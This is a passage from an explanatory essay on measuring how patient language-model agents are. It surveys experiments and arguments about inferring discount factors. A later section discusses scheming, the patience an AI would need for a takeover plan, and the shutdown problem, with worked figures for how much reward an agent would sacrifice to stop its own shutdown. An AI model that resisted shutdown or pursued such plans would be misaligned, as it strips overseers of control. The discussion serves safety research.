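Choukhmane and colleagues accounted for more rival causes than Cook and colleagues did, by including the risks of death, job loss and poor returns in their model. They also found that the translation step made little difference to the advice. But GPT-5.2 was advising other people about their money. An adviser can recommend heavy saving to a client and still spend its own budget quickly, so the estimate is weak evidence of how GPT-5.2 would run the business in the earlier example.

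### Waiting for a larger reward

Two large experiments adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait and get two. In *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, language-model agents decided each minute for 19 minutes whether to keep waiting, in 19,200 runs. About 12.5% of the agents ate at the start, 24.1% ate at some point, and the rest waited until the end.

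These waiting times don't convert readily into a discount factor. Suppose the agent is sure it can have one treat now or two after 19 minutes. An exponential discounter should wait if 2γ¹⁹ is at least 1, which means γ is at least 0.964 per minute. If waiting is worthwhile at the start, it is even more worthwhile later, when less time remains, so the discounter has no reason to give up partway. The same is true of hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounters.

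Discounting can therefore explain why an agent eats immediately or never eats, but not why it waits ten minutes and then eats. Nearly 12% of the agents waited a while and then ate. They may have chosen partly at random, begun to doubt that the second treat would come, or played a character who was losing patience. Giving up can be sensible if an agent doesn't know how long the wait will be, because a long wait so far may mean that a long wait remains. An average waiting time combines the effects of all these causes.

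The agents' behaviour depended heavily on the characters they were assigned. In any given minute, the odds of eating were about 66 times as high for agents playing a child as for agents playing an adult. Agents told that they felt neutral about the treat had 0.03 times the odds of those told that they craved it. When the experimenters removed both the ages and the cravings, nearly all the agents waited until the end. The overall figure of 75.9% therefore depends on which characters the experimenters chose and how often they used them.

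More thinking did not help the agents to wait. The odds of eating were 1.42 times as high for agents that had to use a tool for asking themselves questions as for agents that could choose whether to use it. The odds were 0.78 times as high for agents that acted alone as for agents whose behaviour was broadcast to others.

In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung ran 84,540 trajectories of a similar task with eight families of models. At each of 20 steps, an agent could delay the reward or claim it and end the episode. They varied the agent's character, whether others could see its choices, and how it deliberated. They estimated the share of agents still waiting at each step and how each condition changed the chance that a waiting agent would claim the reward at the next step. Statisticians call that chance a hazard, but here it reflects the agent's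 own decision to stop, not an outside risk.

They also classified the reasons in 13,780 explanations from agents that had claimed the reward. Agents that claimed early mostly wrote about impulses, while those that claimed later wrote more about fatigue or about costs and benefits. Agents referred more to social norms when others could see their choices. Longer explanations were more likely to contain arguments both for waiting and for claiming. A language model doesn't get tired after 15 steps as a child would, so the references to fatigue may come from the story it is acting out. The explanations are still a reason to be careful about fitting a single γ, because it would have to summarise agents that gave quite different reasons for the same action.

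These experiments can show when agents abandon a plan. To estimate γ from the same task, an experimenter would need to tell the agents exactly when the later reward will arrive, remove the characters, and vary the size of the reward and the length of the wait until the agents are indifferent.

### Choosing between two payments

The earliest estimates for language models come from asking them to choose between less money sooner and more money later. Ali Goli and Amandeep Singh reported in 2024 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were both less patient than people. GPT-3.5 tended to take the earlier payment whatever the amounts were, so its answers gave no meaningful discount rate. GPT-4 did weigh the amount against the delay, but its discount rates were considerably higher than people's. Both models were more patient when the questions were in languages such as German and Mandarin, in which speakers often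 use the present tense to talk about the future.

Newer models look much more patient. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models a choice between $100 now and a larger amount after one month, six months, one year or five years. They asked each question 20 times, half of them with the options in reverse order. For every yearly interest rate from 0% to 20%, in steps of 0.1%, they calculated how many of each model's choices the rate could explain. They averaged this score over the four delays and used the rate with the highest average as the model's estimate.

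The rates ranged from 3.8% a year for GPT-5 mini (a yearly γ of about 0.96) to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (about 0.89). Most were between 4% and 8%. Fish and colleagues also report how well the best-fitting rate explained each model's choices, which they call reliability. Reliability was 0.98 for GPT-5 and 0.75 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and it tended to be higher for newer models. In a separate test of competence, they gave 15 of the models a single clear objective in the same kind of task, and all 15 scored at least 0.94 out of 1.

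Because the test uses several delays, it can show when a single discount rate doesn't fit. In an earlier round with three models, GPT-4o's implied rate was about twice as high for a one-month delay as for longer ones. Fish and colleagues suggest that the model may have allowed for a fixed cost of switching to the later payment. This explanation fits quite well, as can be seen in the table, which compares GPT-4o with an imaginary agent that discounts at 6% a year and also wants 60 cents for waiting at all.

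| Delay | GPT-4o | 6% a year plus 60 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 13.4% | 13.1% |
| 6 months | 6.6% | 7.2% |
| 1 year | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| 5 years | 6.3% | 6.1% |

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues ran a similar test on one model and suggested hyperbolic discounting instead. Doubling all the amounts would help distinguish the two explanations. If there is a fixed cost, it would matter half as much, so the one-month rate would fall to about 10%, whereas a hyperbolic discounter's rates would stay the same.

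The larger problem is that money has an opportunity cost. Rates of 4% to 8% are close to what people commonly earn on investments or pay on loans, so the models may be applying what they have read about interest. The test reduces the effects of random answers and the order of the options, but it assumes that the models value money in proportion to its amount, and it does not separate patience from the return on savings, inflation or doubts about being paid. A version in which the model can't save or invest the money would be more informative.

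Fish and colleagues also tested whether small changes in the prompt mattered by inserting 36 different names into the question for six of the models. The choice of model accounted for 97.9% of the variation in the estimated rate, and the names had no significant effect overall. This test kept the decision in the same setting, however. When Cook and colleagues changed the setting from a job search to an asset sale, some estimates of γ moved by 0.4 or more. Fish and colleagues treat such scores mainly as a way to rank models, and leave open whether the interest rates would carry over to other contexts.

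### Telling a model to be patient

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, measured how far instructions could change a model's answers. They gave 12 models a list of eight choices between a smaller payment sooner and 20 cents in four weeks, and asked each model for the number of the first question where it would choose to wait. From this number they calculated a discount factor, which could range from 0.62 to 0.95. Their measure, the Manipulability of Time Orientation, is a model's average discount factor when told to be future-oriented minus its average when told to be present-oriented, so the highest possible score is 0.33.

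Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 mini came close to this maximum. Several other models hardly responded, and some, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to be future-oriented. The two responsive models also waited more when told to act as a finance minister, and less when told they were living through a disaster. None of the models responded to being told they lived in Iran, the United States or Europe.

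A high score shows that a model understands what patience means in this task and will act it out when asked, but not what it would do without the instruction. A low score is also ambiguous, because a model would score zero if it had very firm preferences or if it ignored the question. Mazyaki and colleagues found that Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer in every trial. They found the answers of Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o so scattered that they compare such models to random number generators.

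The test also can't measure high levels of patience. Its highest discount factor, 0.95, corresponds to a choice between 19 cents now and 20 cents in four weeks. Over a year, that compounds to about 0.51, a discount rate of roughly 95%. All 16 models in EconEvals had much lower rates, so the four-week test would put them all at its upper limit. The format also mattered a lot for GPT-4o, which gave fairly consistent answers when Fish and colleagues asked it to choose between two payments, but scattered ones when Mazyaki and colleagues asked it for a switching point.

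### Looking inside a model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked language models questions about money and also examined a model's internal activations. The questions were a standard list of 27 choices that psychologists give to people. They fitted the hyperbolic formula to the answers and found an α below 0.005 a day for the models, compared with about 0.013 for people. At those rates, a payment 30 days away would keep at least 87% of its value for the models and about 72% for people. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model favour immediate rewards more, but made an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

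A second test shows why these answers need careful interpretation. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, and some prompts gave a deadline by which the money had to arrive. If the deadline is between one and five years away, only the $20,000 can arrive in time, so patience is irrelevant. Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, still chose the ten-year payment about half the time. Its choices depended mostly on the position of the options in the prompt, and the size of the later payment made almost no difference.

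Without a deadline, the same model gave stable answers when the researchers swapped the options. An observer who saw only those answers might have concluded that it had a clear time preference. With these deadlines, several leading models, including GPT-5.4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly 95% to 100% of the time. The smaller Claude models also did well, but they seemed to follow a simple two-way rule that failed when the deadlines were longer. A deadline test is an easy way to check whether a model connects delays to outcomes at all, and would be worth running before estimating γ.

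To find where Qwen3-4B makes these choices, Rios-Sialer and colleagues copied activations between a run in which it chose the sooner option and one in which it chose the later option, in both directions, and checked whether the choice changed. The most important components were in the upper half of the model's layers, from layer 17 to layer 35. A simple classifier using the activations at layer 26 could tell short-term from long-term choices with 99.2% accuracy. The same region also contains information about whether a chain of reasoning is reliable, so it isn't devoted to time preference.

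They then tried to steer the model by adding a vector to its activations, much as Cook and colleagues had done. At layer 22, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. In open-ended answers, the model wrote more about strategy and less about urgent problems. Stronger steering made its writing worse. The best layers for steering were lower than the best layer for reading the preference, so researchers can't necessarily change a preference at a layer where they can detect it.

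These interventions show that something inside the model affects whether it chooses the sooner or the later option, but not that it computes a weight for each delay. A vector that made the model trust promises more, or focus more on the larger number, could have the same effect. Researchers could try to distinguish these explanations by steering the model and repeating the deadline test, because a change in patience alone should not make it choose money that arrives after the deadline.

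The table lists each study's estimate with one assumption that it did not test.

| Study | Task | Estimate | Untested assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook and colleagues | Accept or refuse job offers | Average γ of 0.2 to 0.8, with steps of a day in the job-search prompt | The models work out the value of waiting correctly |
| Choukhmane and colleagues | Advise people on saving and investing | γ of 1.034 a year, or 0.990 with a detailed prompt | The advice comes from weighing consumption at different ages |
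| *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* | Wait up to 19 minutes for a treat | No γ; 75.9% waited to the end | Behaviour in an assigned character reflects the model's own patience |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Delay or claim a reward over 20 steps | No γ; the chance of claiming at each step | The reasons that agents give are the causes of their choices |
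| Goli and Singh | Choose between two payments | Less patient than people | The models treat the payments as real and certain |
| Fish and colleagues | Choose between $100 now and more later | 3.8% to 11.4% a year, or γ of 0.96 to 0.89 | The models ignore what they could earn on the money |
| Mazyaki and colleagues | Name the point at which waiting becomes worthwhile | A change in γ of up to 0.33 between instructions | Following an instruction reveals a preference |
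| Rios-Sialer and colleagues | Answer 27 questions about money | α below 0.005 a day | The models treat the later payment as certain |

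## When impatience can be called a property of the agent

An estimate of γ describes some choices that an observer has recorded. Calling the agent impatient goes further, because it implies something about choices that nobody has seen yet, such as what the agent would do with a better planner or a safer business. The argument from the estimate to the trait has three premises:

1. A low γ fits the agent's behaviour.
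2. No rival explanation fits as well.
3. The same γ still fits when the agent's beliefs, tools, prompts and tasks change.

Therefore, the agent is impatient. This conclusion isn't certain, since there may be an explanation nobody has thought of, but it would be reasonable if all three premises held.

### Whether a low discount factor fits

A low γ that fits the behaviour is often too easy to find. When the reward is unknown, every γ fits with some reward function, so the observer has to state the reward before the fit means anything. Even under the original example's assumptions, the business agent's refusal fits every weekly γ below 0.909.

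The best-fitting γ may also fit badly. Suppose the owner makes the agent 100 offers, and the best γ matches 60 of its decisions. If the agent refused 70 of the offers, an observer who guessed "refuse" every time would have done better. A fair test is to estimate γ from the agent's decisions on some of the offers, use it to predict the decisions on the rest, and compare its accuracy with that of a simple rule like this one.

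### Whether behaviour can rule out the rivals

A planning depth of nine weeks or a 10% weekly chance of closure would explain the refusal just as well as impatience does. The tests described earlier can rule out such alternatives one at a time. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observed behaviour could rule out all of them.

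"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes an agent as a reward function combined with a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The paper assumes the observer already knows the agent's policy perfectly, so further observation would add nothing. Even then, any reward function fits if the observer pairs it with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces that policy.

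Scientists who have too many explanations usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. They argue that this doesn't help:

1. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy. The shortest program for the policy is therefore hardly longer than the shortest program for any pair that fits.
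2. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into an absurd pair. One such pair combines a planner that considers only the immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent actually does and 0 for everything else.
3. The absurd pairs are therefore close to the simplest possible.
4. A sensible pair, which matches human judgements about what the agent wants and where it goes wrong, contains much more detail and is probably longer.

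The absurd pair in step 2 amounts to an agent with γ = 0. An observer who relied on simplicity alone could therefore describe any agent, however far-sighted, as completely impatient.

We also can't use simplicity to tell whether an agent is pursuing a goal well or pursuing the opposite goal badly. The business agent might want money and plan fairly well, or it might want to lose money and always choose the worst plan for losing it. Both descriptions fit the same behaviour and are about equally simple.

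Step 4 is the weakest part of the argument, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. A sensible pair can be complicated and still be the shortest way to produce the policy. If an engineer writes an agent that runs value iteration with γ = 0.9 on a fixed list of rewards, that code may be the shortest program for the agent's behaviour. Any absurd pair would then have to include it and add a few lines. The difference in length would be small, though, and could depend on the programming language. It's also unclear whether the shortest program for a language model's behaviour would contain a separate planner and reward function.

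### Ordinary assumptions about agents

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, so they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. Evans and colleagues found such agreement when they showed 120 people the routes Alice and Beth took through the town. The participants had already seen two walks that suggested a preference for the vegetarian café. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's.

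Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether an algorithm could use assumptions like these:

- The agent plans in the same way in similar tasks.
- The agent's planning is close to optimal.
- The observer knows the agent's reward in some of the tasks.

Consistent planning alone isn't enough, because an agent's mirror image also plans consistently. Either of the other assumptions helps rule out the mirror image.

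When the rewards are known for some tasks, a neural network first learns how the agent plans in those tasks. The algorithm then keeps the network fixed and looks for rewards that would make it reproduce the agent's behaviour in the other tasks. Shah and colleagues tried this on simulated agents moving around a grid, including hyperbolic discounters and agents with a short planning depth. Learning the planner sometimes gave better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong kind of planner. But an exact model of a rational agent usually did better, even if it was slightly wrong, because the network could only approximate planning and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit of learning the planner.

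The owner of the business could likewise give the agent some tasks with known rewards, estimate γ there, and apply the estimate to the business. This works only if the agent plans the same way in both settings. Shah and colleagues think people probably have different biases in different tasks, and the same may be true of AI agents.

Assuming that the agent plans well is riskier, because that assumption, rather than the agent's behaviour, can decide the question. Under this assumption, an observer who treats γ as part of what the agent wants will interpret the refusal as impatience, while one who treats discounting as a planning error, as Shah and colleagues treat hyperbolic discounting, will look for a hidden cost.

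### Whether the estimate survives a change

If impatience is a property of the agent, γ should stay the same when circumstances change, though the agent's choices may change. Even an impatient agent should pay more for an improvement if it learns that the business is less likely to close. The table shows what the improvement is worth to two agents with different beliefs about the weekly chance of closure. In the last two rows, the gain of 1 a week starts only after a year.

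| | γ = 1 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of closure, gain starts next week | 9 | 4.3 |
| 1% chance of closure, gain starts next week | 99 | 8.2 |
| 10% chance of closure, gain starts after a year | 0.04 | Less than 0.001 |
| 1% chance of closure, gain starts after a year | 59 | 0.02 |

At a price of 10, both agents refuse the original offer while they expect a 10% chance of closure. When that chance falls to 1%, the patient agent values the improvement at 99 and accepts, but the impatient agent still refuses.

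An owner who had concluded from the first refusal that the patient agent didn't care about the future could make the serious mistake of letting it negotiate contracts unsupervised, assuming it would never give up money now for influence next year. That would seem safe while the agent valued a gain starting after a year at 0.04, but one good financial report could raise this value to 59 without changing the agent's preferences.

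The business agent consists of a language model, its instructions and its tools. If γ is 0.9 under many different instructions, it is fair to call the model itself impatient. If γ is 0.9 only when the instructions emphasise protecting cash, the impatience belongs to the whole system the owner set up, and the same model might be patient in another business. In earlier experiments, rewording a problem changed some models' implied γ so much that those estimates are poor evidence about the models themselves.

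The changes also have to be ones for which the rival explanations predict different behaviour. If the owner rewords the same offer 20 times and the agent always refuses, that shows the wording doesn't matter much, but it doesn't distinguish impatience from a fear of closure. An agent that knows someone is assessing it may also have reasons to act short-sightedly.

Finding that γ is stable doesn't explain why the agent discounts. An agent whose discounting is a habit left over from training could still reasonably be called impatient, because it does give later rewards less weight. But the owner should mention the habit, because retraining could remove it.

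### If γ is only a tool for prediction

On the instrumentalist view, the premises are stronger than necessary, because a time preference is just the γ that best predicts an agent's behaviour. This resembles revealed preference in economics, where economists infer what people want from what they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann object that failing to reach a goal doesn't mean that someone wanted to fail. Evans and colleagues give the example of a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

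An instrumentalist could reply that the wish to quit also affects behaviour. The person might buy nicotine patches or ask friends not to offer them cigarettes, and a model that predicted all of this would have to include the wish.

The instrumentalist and trait views make the same predictions while the agent and its circumstances stay the same, but they can differ when the task changes. Suppose γ = 0.9 predicts how the business agent buys equipment. If this discount factor is a trait, the agent should also pay at most 9 for a staff training course that saves 1 a week for ever. An instrumentalist has no particular reason to expect this, and could use γ = 0.9 for equipment and γ = 0.98 for training.

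Their predictions can also differ when someone modifies the agent. An instrumentalist who has seen only choices about permanent income would assign γ = 0.9 to both a true discounter and a patient agent that plans nine weeks ahead. On the trait view, only the discounter is impatient, so doubling the planning depth should raise only the patient agent's highest price, from 9 to 18.

In practice, a careful instrumentalist would include planning depth and the risk of closure in the model if doing so improved its predictions. If the same γ then predicted the agent's choices through every change, including changes to its planner, little disagreement would remain between the two views.

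### Assistants that misjudge a person's patience

A discount factor γ can be useful even if it doesn't describe anyone's time preference. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin et al., 2025) studies an AI assistant that encourages a simulated person to pursue a distant goal, such as completing physical therapy, instead of a nearby distraction, such as television. The person discounts hyperbolically, and a reminder makes them more far-sighted for one step. An assistant that models the person as an exponential discounter can fail to send a reminder they need or send one they don't.

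Suppose therapy gives a reward of 1 after five steps, and the person has α = 0.2, so they value it at 0.5. The table shows what assistants with two different assumptions would do:

| Immediate reward from television | Person without a reminder | Assistant assuming γ = 0.9 | Assistant assuming γ = 0.833 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | Watches television | Values therapy at 0.59, sends no reminder | Values therapy at 0.40, sends a reminder |
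| 0.45 | Chooses therapy | Values therapy at 0.59, sends no reminder | Values therapy at 0.40, sends a reminder |

The assistant with γ = 0.9 misses a necessary reminder in the first row, while the one with γ = 0.833 sends an unnecessary reminder in the second. The value 0.833 is 1/(1+α). Moore and colleagues prove that, in simple problems of this kind, an assistant using this γ never misses a necessary reminder if it assumes reminders are fully effective.

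A hyperbolic model of the person performed very well when the assistant knew how actions changed the person's situation. But when the assistant had to learn this from experience, the exponential model with γ = 1/(1+α) did better on average across 1,000 random problems. The hyperbolic model predicted the person's values more accurately, but its errors led to more missed reminders. The result may not apply to people who change their minds as a date approaches, because Moore and colleagues did not model such people.

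The assistant's γ led to good decisions, but the simulated person doesn't discount exponentially, and the assistant chose that γ to be cautious. Good decisions are therefore weak evidence that a γ is a property of the person, though an instrumentalist might still count them as a success for the exponential model.

Mistaking another problem for impatience can be worse. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student has misjudged how long the work would take, but an assistant that assumed hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

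### Patience in arguments about AI safety

In his analysis of scheming, Carlsmith warns against assuming that short training episodes produce agents with short-term goals. He defines an episode as the period over which training directly pushes a model to care about the consequences of its actions. If engineers reward a model for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes, training doesn't directly push it to care about coins after that. But it could still learn to want as many coins as possible over all time, because a model with this goal might perform just as well in training.

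Engineers can also use short-term rewards to encourage long-term goals. If they reward the business agent each day for decisions that look good for long-run profit, and judge those decisions well, the agent may get the most reward by actually pursuing long-run profit. The length of its training episodes would then be a poor guide to its γ.

Conversely, an agent can appear to care about the future when it doesn't. Carlsmith describes an experiment by David Krueger and colleagues in which an agent could take a reward of 1 for itself each day or give 10 to the next day's agent. The training algorithm ignored rewards from later days, but two of the five agents shown learned to give almost 90% of the time. Carlsmith tentatively suggests that this happened because the algorithm scored each action by its average reward. Agents that usually gave had usually received 10 from the day before, so giving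 had a high average reward.

An AI system that sought to take over the world would also need to care about outcomes far enough ahead for its plan to succeed and for the power to be useful. The patience required depends on how fast the plan works. Suppose a plan is certain to succeed, and the agent gives up 10 units of reward now to gain 100 later. If the gain comes after 100 weeks, the agent needs a weekly γ of at least 0.977, but if it comes after ten weeks, 0.794 is enough. An agent with γ = 0.9 would reject the slow plan and accept the fast one, so a low γ offers less protection as agents become able to act faster.

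*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) examines the difficulty of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves that agents satisfying some conditions that seem harmless will often try to interfere with the button, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more to do so.

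For example, suppose the business agent gets a reward of 1 every week while it runs and nothing after shutdown. There is a 50% chance that the owner will shut it down just before the reward due in 20 weeks. With γ = 0.9, the agent would give up to 0.6 of immediate reward to prevent this, and with γ = 0.99 it would give up to 41. Making the agent less patient would reduce its incentive to interfere, but would also stop it from making investments that the owner wants. Even at γ = 0.909, the lowest value at which it would buy the improvement, it would give up to 0.8 to avoid shutdown.

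*Revisiting the shutdown problem* challenges Thornley's condition that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. It gives the example of a dog that would like to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running unless someone asks it to shut down. If it cares about respecting human wishes, it will mind tampering with the button after such a request.

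A shutdown request can also change what an agent expects to happen if it keeps running. Suppose the request convinces the agent that continuing has a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a year, which it would count as a loss of 10,000. If continuing would otherwise earn it 1 a week from next week on, the two sides compare as follows:

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of continuing, before the possible disaster | 9 | 99 |
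| Discounted expected loss from the disaster | 0.8 | 119 |
| Agent's choice | Keeps running | Shuts down |

Here the patient agent is easier to shut down, because it gives more weight to the disaster. This holds only if the agent cares about the disaster and believes the warning. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* accepts that Thornley's argument could still apply to agents that care little about human preferences, but says that the argument's defenders would need to show that future agents will be like this. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train agents not to tamper with the button.

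The paper also discusses a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that applies only when γ is high enough. They consider a new situation in which an agent can shut down or move to a state that it can keep revisiting. For any reward function that makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the rewards of these two states makes shutdown a worse choice. If training leaves all such reward functions equally likely, the agent will probably avoid shutdown when there are many states it could revisit. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* rejects the assumption that they are equally likely, because trained models apply what they have learned to new situations.

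Impatience may not be necessary for safe shutdown either. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to have no preference about how long an episode lasts, but to collect as much reward as possible within whatever length it has. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes an episode that lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. Such an agent presses the button about half the time, even if the extra steps would let it collect much more reward. It gives up some useful work, but it can still plan patiently within the longer episode.

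### A form for reporting an estimate

A report on an agent's time preference should give the estimate along with the assumptions and tests behind it. The form below is for the business agent, in a case where its planning notes gave a 10% weekly chance of closure and the owner then showed it convincing evidence that the chance was 1%.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | The language model, its instructions and its tools, with version numbers |
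| Behaviour | Refused to pay 10 for an extra 1 a week; highest price was 9 |
| Length of a step | One week |
| Assumed reward | Money, in proportion to its amount, with no hidden costs |
| Estimate if closure is impossible | γ = 0.9 |
| Test | Lowered the believed chance of closure from 10% to 1%; highest price rose to 99 |
| Estimate after allowing for closure | γ = 1 |
| Changes not yet tested | Other instructions and other kinds of spending |
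| Conclusion | The agent refused because it expected the business to close. There is no evidence that it is impatient. |

If the agent's highest price had instead risen from 4.3 to 8.2, the estimate after allowing for closure would be γ = 0.9. The owner could then write that the agent appears impatient when buying equipment under these instructions, provided it plans far enough ahead and has no hidden costs.
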